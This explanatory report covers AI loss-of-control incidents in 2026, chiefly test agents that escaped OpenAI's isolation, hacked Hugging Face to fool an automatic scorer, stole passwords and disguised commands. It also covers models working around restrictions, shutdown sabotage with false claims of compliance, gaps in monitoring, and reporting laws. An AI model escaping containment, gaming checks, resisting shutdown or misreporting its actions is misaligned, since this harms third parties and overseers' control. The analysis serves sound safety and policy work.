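| Microsoft | A task that a model cannot finish within the rules | The model must fail the task, and must accept shutdown | The draft has not yet shaped any training |

Anthropic recommends that all AI developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. It expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it, partly because future models may detect and manipulate tests. It does promise to publish what it knows about its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk.

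OpenAI's framework of May 2026 sets out a more detailed procedure for critical safety incidents, covering detection, investigation, response and reporting to outside bodies. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its older *Preparedness Framework*, but still used it in September to classify a model called Astra. *Path to Astra* describes Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Such a model may also find flaws in the sandbox meant to contain it.

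In the September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind called its capability levels for misalignment exploratory and did not define how much of this risk it would accept. The 2026 edition merges misalignment with the risks of automated AI research. According to ConductAtlas, the company also acknowledges that automated monitoring will probably not be enough in the long run if models become much better at reasoning about how to achieve their goals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new edition, welcomes the stronger security but calls the governance section thin and objects that the company still relies mainly on its own judgement.

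Microsoft's draft code covers how a model should behave when it meets an obstacle. If an agent compiling a sales report is denied access to a database, it must report that it could not finish, even if it could find another way in. The rule is meant to prevent escapes that start because an agent treats a security barrier as one more problem to solve, without any wish for freedom. It will also make some agents less useful, since customers pay for finished work. Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion, and plans for a revised code to guide development from 2027. Training may not make a model follow the rule reliably, so the company would still need barriers for the cases where it does not. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued similarly in October that companies should treat advanced models as insiders who might err or be compromised.

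### Commercial pressure

Safeguards cost money and take time. According to eWeek, OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed for the monitored work. A company that spends this much on safety may fall behind one that does not, and companies' safety policies reflect their fear of falling behind.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this unconditional pledge in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on leading models.

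Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. "Highly capable" means, roughly, that a model could replace the company's entire research staff at a comparable cost, or that AI is helping to double the pace of AI progress. If a close rival presses ahead with weak safeguards, which is when commercial pressure is strongest, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

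The argument for this change has some force, but every developer can use it. Suppose three developers each add a 1 per cent risk of a disastrous escape. If one pauses, it removes about a third of the total risk, unless its absence makes the other two more dangerous. To justify continuing, Anthropic has to assume that its pause would deprive the world of something more valuable than that reduction, such as its safety research or its influence on rivals. If all three developers assume this about themselves, none will pause.

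OpenAI has left itself a similar way out. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. In July 2026, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models appeared to have passed the level at which the company had pledged to pause development. OpenAI did pause its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, after one of the year's incidents.

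Anthropic has also shown that a company can slow down without an emergency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that competition can improve safety rather than erode it, through a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract staff and customers and rivals then copy them. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

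The delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because it continued its smaller research projects and expects them to make up part of the time. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders would react if a rival took the lead during a year-long pause.

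A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it chooses. Anthropic issued five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews. Both Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, concede that voluntary promises are not enough. Anthropic writes that third parties with authority over all leading developers should judge the developers' safety arguments, and Amodei wants legislation that requires testing and limits the pace of development.

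### Mistaken staff, disloyal staff and AI colleagues

Many of these safeguards protect a model from outsiders, but employees can get past some of them by doing their jobs. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, no insider, including the chief executive and the engineers with the most access, should be able to use it to cause a catastrophe. In May 2025, however, it decided that its own security standard does not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level of capability. It now plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious conduct by people or AI systems. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework adds protection against insiders for models that people could misuse.

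Honest managers can be wrong too, and they usually have the last word. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They need approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky. At OpenAI, leaders can overrule an internal advisory group, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A dispute over OpenAI's safety staff shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such arrangements. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

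Anthropic's main answer is to let more people see the evidence and object. It promises to show each complete risk report to at least 200 employees, accept anonymous complaints and protect those who make them. It must also obtain an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so the company may have acted before they finish.

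A developer's newest insiders are its AI systems. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the company's plan to treat its own agents as potential insider threats. As AI takes over more of a developer's work, it may review other agents' work, write the code for the next model and help assess whether that model is safe. A single hidden flaw could then affect several safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that highly capable AI might produce much of the evidence about its own safety, and that people should then examine whether it has manipulated that evidence.

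Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that a severe, hidden misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely. It also includes a review of this assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own AI. Among the limitations, the company lists the possibility that its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes and recognise tests more often than it thinks. Claude's review may catch errors of reasoning, but it cannot establish whether Claude is trustworthy.

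Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. After training each model that advances the state of the art, it will also try waiting 14 days before using that model to improve later ones. Amodei admits that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require, but argues that even a short wait gives researchers time to study the model first.

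## What happened when AI agents got out in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. They got past the isolation that should have kept them off the internet, and OpenAI's monitoring did not stop them in time. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Both companies have published detailed accounts of the July break-in, which offers more evidence than any other case about how institutions notice, report and stop an escape.

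The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

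### Six weeks of warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the intrusion. In May, agents that it meant to keep separate began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service. Late that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent doing this and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the agents' message board, but OpenAI acknowledges that those on call saw no need to stop the test.

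On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded and crashed the shared service. The next day, investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the flaws it had found, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

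People at OpenAI had therefore seen the most important facts by late June. But the leaders who handled the July crash did not know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered. They repaired particular flaws, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for others. Gruetzemacher warns against lifting emergency measures before the threat is gone, and OpenAI's restart shows how easily a company can do so without realising it.

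OpenAI also had a better alarm system, but it did not cover these tests. During much of OpenAI's training and internal coding work, AI monitors read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim may make the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, and nobody stopped it on 27 June.

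### Hugging Face shuts the agents out

The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday 11 July. Once they could run commands on one machine there, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator rights over several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private collections of the company's code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in less than a week. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

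Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, though not immediately. The monitoring uses a language model to sort through security alerts and look for connections between them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later report, notes that several security tools produced warnings during the attack, but none ranked as urgent enough for anyone to connect them while the agents were spreading. Hugging Face has since changed its system so a serious alert reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

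After detecting the agents, Hugging Face cut off their access, closed the routes they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords and keys. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports that staff wanted AI models to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried commercial models, which refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own computers, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. An open-weight model helped the defenders in this case, although such models also make containment harder.

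The damage was limited. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had opened any customer content beyond five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar test. It also found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of bulk copying in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data was taken.

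Hugging Face reported the attack to the authorities before anyone knew whose agents they were. Booth writes that the company went to the local police, and The Decoder reports that it contacted the FBI. The company's statement mentions "law enforcement agencies" in the plural, so both may be right. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main US law against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from its maker and led to a conviction. OpenAI did not intend the break-in or know about it, which prosecutors would have to address. Schneier also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

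### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

Hugging Face told the public about the attack on Thursday 16 July. It said that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but it couldn't say which model or whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

Meanwhile, its agents were still active. Some had lost access to Hugging Face and were working their way deeper into OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there. Over the next few hours, agents gained administrator rights over a research cluster. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alarm.

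Even then, OpenAI did not know it had found Hugging Face's attacker. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords in files the agents had stored outside the company, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the passwords. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its systems. During its investigation, it had also seen the address of an OpenAI system and the same outside storage account. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

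Accounts of these events give different dates. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* puts the agents' escape between 11 and 13 July, but according to OpenAI those are the dates of the intrusion, and the agents had been back on the internet since 8 July. Reports that the attack lasted two and a half days count from the entry into Hugging Face, and reports of four and a half days count from the agents' preparations elsewhere on 9 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's written report.

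Hugging Face probably detected the agents on Monday 13 July. In its statement of 16 July, the company gave the date only as "earlier this week", but Wijk and colleagues note that it reports cutting the agents' access that Monday, which matches the agents' own records. OpenAI said in its July announcement that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That is true of the alarm on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to establish the connection.

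OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the public. Booth explains that California and New York require developers to report safety incidents only above a very high threshold, such as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face would still have known, but other developers might have learned much less about how their own tests could fail.

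### The limits of the outside inquiry

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping control of AI. They spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' work, most of which lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

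The company also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. It did not ask the investigators to judge its safeguards, its investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. It could remove confidential information from their report, but the investigators write that the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run experiments on the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

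The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered some of the agents in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

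Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for letting outsiders investigate, but object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The investigation's scope matters for judging institutions because outsiders examined the agents' conduct, while the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. That account is probably accurate in outline, because it embarrasses the company that published it. But an outsider with wider powers could have asked who advised against stopping the test on 27 June, what they knew, and whether commercial deadlines influenced the decision.

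### Anthropic's incidents

In April 2026 Anthropic also disclosed that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access. Booth recounts that the company realised this when a researcher having lunch in a park received an e-mail from the model. Anthropic later searched its records for other cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. The four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, and no model had to break out of containment.

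Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic filter that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The filter blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a filter is less useful when a test deliberately includes internet access, because the agent is then allowed to be online and what matters is what it does there.

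On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Without that access, the evaluations reveal less about how a model will behave online.

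Small incidents can go unnoticed for a long time. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was hard to catch because the police had no reason to suspect that it came from an AI company's test, and Anthropic had to find one form among an enormous number of recorded actions.

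### Had the agents "gone rogue"?

News coverage soon said that an OpenAI model "went rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the phrase to the company, but OpenAI's announcement of 21 July did not use it. OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal".

The investigators found that the agents' goal was even narrower than it had seemed. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they assumed that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had found the answers in the permitted way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have had full marks without attacking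 Hugging Face.

Dubach argues that an AI is not rogue just because it takes thousands of actions, and that explanations that look only at the model leave out the security, tools and access rights around it. One of OpenAI's experiments supports him. When the company gave a model the instructions and software that surround ordinary ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. On this reading, the incident was more an industrial accident than a revolt, because OpenAI gave very persistent agents impossible tasks, removed most of the restraints and left a way out.

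The agents' written reasoning makes that reading less reassuring. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but chose to pursue its goal anyway. Another hesitated, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The models were capable of refusing, since some called the attack unethical and would not join in. Others stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access for the group. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded this kind of cheating, and that the cheating had become more common during the run.

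Cotra considers the incident a major warning, and possibly the last clear one. In a statement that Jackson and Ford quote, she called it "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier documented cases. Six months earlier, a typical case involved a single agent editing a test so it would pass. Cotra fears that after another jump of this size, agents might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disable the monitoring that could expose it and recruit each new model the company trains. As the company handed more of its work to AI, these agents could come to control the company. She expects agents to be able to take the first step within about six months of the incident.

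This is a forecast, and much of it depends on agents acquiring an aim that lasts beyond a test. As far as anyone can tell, the July agents had no such aim. They experimented with falsifying the records of their own work, but to deceive the scorer rather than their human supervisors. The inquiry did not cover whether they would have done worse under other circumstances. Cotra replies that the same techniques would also deceive people, and that the agents could probably have been much stealthier if they had been trying to fool humans.

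"Rogue" describes the agents' motives poorly, but Hugging Face had to deal with the stolen passwords whatever the motives. In a real example of instrumental convergence, the agents gathered access and allies because these seemed useful for reaching a trivial goal. The incident does not meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of loss of control, since OpenAI could end the attack by ending the runs. The damage would make it a deviation, the mildest of the three degrees on Apollo's scale.

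### Which institutions worked, and how fast

The companies' accounts make it possible to measure how long each step took.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From OpenAI staff seeing unauthorised internet access to OpenAI stopping the tests for good | About eight weeks |
| From the agents entering Hugging Face to Hugging Face cutting them off | About two and a half days |
| From Hugging Face cutting them off to telling the public | Three days |
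| From Hugging Face's announcement to OpenAI recognising its own agents | Four days |
| From OpenAI's alarm on 19 July to the first shutdowns | Five and a half hours |
| From Claude's false police tip to its detection and reporting | About two months |

Hugging Face did best, although it was the victim and knew least about the attacker. It detected the agents, removed them and warned others within a week. Once the two companies began cooperating, they compared a few passwords and within a day answered a question that neither had been able to answer alone. OpenAI's internal reporting worked, but late, as did Anthropic's detection of the police tip. Police and regulators played little part in stopping the agents. The police had a report of a crime but no suspect until OpenAI came forward, and nobody needed the power to order a shutdown, the subject of the AI Kill Switch Act. After the incident,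 OpenAI tightened its safeguards and paused some of its training, again by its own decision.

These times would be too slow for the hypothetical system whose copies double every day. Such a system would have grown almost sixfold in the two and a half days that Hugging Face needed, and sixteenfold in the four days that OpenAI took to recognise its agents. The real agents did not multiply this way. Their models ran on OpenAI's chips throughout, so OpenAI never had to search for copies on other people's hardware or ask a foreign government for help. Even within its own network, OpenAI took until 29 July to find and shut down one last version of the research model's family.

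Hugging Face's success may also look better than it was. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the number of recorded actions fell by about half that day and by more than two-thirds the next. The company therefore shut out an attack that was already shrinking, and did not have to keep out a full-strength adversary determined to return.

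The agents also didn't try very hard to stay hidden. They crashed a service, probed networks conspicuously and left tens of thousands of messages that people could later read. Noisy behaviour that a system trying to hide would avoid set off the alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of whether institutions could find an AI that kept quiet for months, and an AI that succeeded in hiding would not appear among the published cases. Anthropic's search of its records could find only what those records contained. In the OpenAI case, agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. These attempts were small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out more serious tampering after 13 July, when the agents got deeper into OpenAI's network.

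## Would people notice an escape in time and agree on what it was?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were noisy, but the public didn't learn whose they were for ten days. Before institutions can respond to an escape together, people have to notice something odd, verify that an AI is acting on its own, trace it to a particular system and developer, and declare an emergency so that others act.

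Any of these steps can fail. Suppose the night staff at a cloud company see a small customer's account renting hundreds of servers. They may assume the customer is having a busy week. If they investigate and find an AI agent, they may think a criminal is directing it. If they rule that out, they may still not know who trained the model or who started it running, especially if it is an open-weight model that anyone could have downloaded. Even if they work all this out quickly, they may not know whom to report it to.

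### Detecting an agent that has permission to be there

Much security software looks for intruders, but an agent that a company has put to work already has a valid password, so defences at the edge of the network don't react to it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, calls a misaligned agent in this position a "synthetic insider threat". Colleagues might notice that a human employee has become secretive or started keeping strange hours, but an agent has no social life for them to observe. It can also gather data and passwords through many small steps, each of which the rules permit.

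In a RAND study of July 2025, Somani and colleagues reviewed the warning signs researchers had found in advanced models and the safety frameworks developers had published. They found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which signs would best warn of it. Detection depended on tests before release and developers' own monitoring afterwards, with little checking by outsiders. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and people can run and modify open-weight models without being monitored. They recommend agreed criteria for detection, standard tests and government tracking of compute. Tracking compute would help in the cloud company's case, because the number of servers is visible even when their purpose is not. Early detection matters because containment measures may not work on an AI that has already gained control of significant resources.

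The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has borrowed a method from intelligence agencies, which list in advance what an enemy would probably do before an attack and then watch for those things. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven indicators for AI:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- manipulating people
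- deceiving people
- acting to avoid shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

They report that researchers had documented all seven by February 2026, many of them in controlled experiments.

When Palisade Research tested whether models would let themselves be shut down mid-task, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model. Models sometimes claimed to have complied while describing steps they had taken to prevent the shutdown. In other experiments, models behaved differently once monitoring seemed to have relaxed. A monitor that relies on a model's own account could miss such behaviour, and so could a single test before release. IST's working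 group therefore wants continuous monitoring after deployment.

In December 2026, one of the three IST researchers argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the problem had grown worse (Verma, 2026). Developers had moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but Verma holds that the ability to detect loss of control, which containment depends on, has not kept pace with what AI can do.

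The July break-in only partly supports Verma's argument. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm in June, but staff let the test continue. Hugging Face caught the agents with the help of a language model, so advances in AI help defenders too. Her argument is stronger for agents that try to hide from people, which the July agents mostly did not do.

### Verifying that nobody is in charge

Thousands of commands a minute suggest that software is at work, but a person may still have ordered the attack. Human attackers already use AI agents for most of the work in some operations, so the victim's records may look much the same either way. The best evidence is usually the agent's instructions and written reasoning, which whoever runs the model holds. Outsiders may have to find out who runs the agent before they can be sure that it acted without human orders. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's records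 were needed to show that nobody had ordered the attack.

People who have the records can still disagree about how to interpret them. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject the popular description of such events but accept that AI systems pose risks. In this dispute, an emergency team most urgently needs to know whether any person can call the agents off. Police can look for a criminal who is running the agents, while a phone call to OpenAI may be enough to stop them if the company is running them by mistake.

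### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how senior officials might handle this uncertainty on a much larger scale. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The players played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security crises, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

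Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seven were current or former senior government leaders, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had one government staff member and 11 analysts, while the fourth consisted entirely of current and former officials.

The game opened with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible, but the players still had to advise the president, and their advice depended on whom they suspected.

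| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| An AI outside anyone's control | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

This is why attribution dominated all four runs. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to help search the world's networks for a runaway AI. Waiting for certainty was also dangerous because more attacks might follow, and players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them to act more aggressively.

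The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was behind the attack. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to turn off the most vulnerable systems, but they did not know which ones these were or whether the government could shut them down.

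In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their goals were unknown. All four groups now called for international cooperation, including with China, and wished a back channel to Beijing already existed. They also wanted backups for essential services and ways to strike back at the agents. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks that any joint response would need. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed over whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage.

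The players kept asking who the attacker was, unsurprisingly, since the designers had withheld that information. The game gives better evidence that experienced people saw the main responses as incompatible, because the designers did not dictate that view. If the players are right, a government that guesses wrong loses time and may also turn a country whose help it needs into an enemy.

The script also probably made attribution easier than it would be in reality. After a week, an official briefing gave the players a correct answer they could rely on. Real agencies might disagree for months, and an attacker could plant evidence against somebody else. The designers chose the one-week gap, so it does not predict how long attribution would take. The game also could not test whether China would cooperate, because no one played China, or whether a proposed shutdown would work, because no one had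 to carry it out. RAND treats the results as an initial view. In later runs, it may give players a way to attribute the attack quickly, to see whether that changes their advice.

### What developers must report

A government could attribute an attack much faster if the developer told it that an agent was missing. Somani and colleagues recommended in 2025 that governments consider making such reports mandatory, and several have since done so. California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the state's attorney general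 can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, another law firm, 2025).

The definition of an incident is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), also a law firm, lists three kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee staff describe as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
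- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

A model that copied its weights to a stranger's servers and hurt nobody would therefore meet none of these three descriptions.

The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that only this fourth category could apply to the Hugging Face break-in, and doubts that it does. One difficulty is that the agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Yet a California State Senate press release about the bill had listed "major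 cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), said California still had to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under other laws, for public nuisance and unfair competition, alleging at least 80 undisclosed loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in (Mills 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). If the allegation is true, the published cases are a small part of the total, and outsiders have been judging the risk from a poor sample.

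New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that require incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report to the state after they determine that an incident occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives developers two days to make a first report after learning of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A cybersecurity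 breach can include a model copying out its own weights, even if nobody is hurt. The European wording therefore comes closer than California's to covering an escape, although it is less clear whether it applies to an unreleased model under test.

These deadlines are better suited to helping governments learn from incidents than to helping them stop one. One copy of the hypothetical system that doubles daily would become eight by New York's 72-hour deadline, 32 by the EU's five-day deadline and 32,768 by California's 15-day deadline. Other companies at risk may wait even longer for official information. California's emergency office will publish its first summary in 2027, with the incidents combined and the companies' names removed. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the text of the law published by Counsel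 Stack.

### When to declare an emergency

Officials who receive a report still have to decide how to respond. In 2025 there was no agreed threshold for an emergency response, and Somani and colleagues found that developers' frameworks also differed on how to pass a warning upwards. IST's researchers have since proposed a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, an emergency in which corrective measures no longer work and harm is spreading on a large scale. At Level 1, warning signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 covers any case with measurable harm, strategic concealment, or at least three of the seven indicators.

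The July incident is hard to place on this scale. An OpenAI employee looking at the alarm on 27 June could reasonably have called it Level 1, because the agents were taking a test. About two weeks later, the agents had done measurable harm to another company and disguised some of their commands, both signs of Level 4. IST's working group expects loss of control to emerge gradually, but officials who wait for a steady climb through the levels could miss a case like this. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that such systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that at critical levels people may have too little time to act after detecting the problem.

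Someone must also have the job of declaring the emergency. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the US government's AI Action Plan left open questions about who had the authority to act. China has gone further, at least in its written guidance. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese national standards committee issued a guide to security emergencies involving generative AI services in September 2025. For incidents that cross borders, Chatham House suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could prepare protocols in advance. Even with these measures, two governments might still disagree about whether the same evidence justified declaring an emergency.

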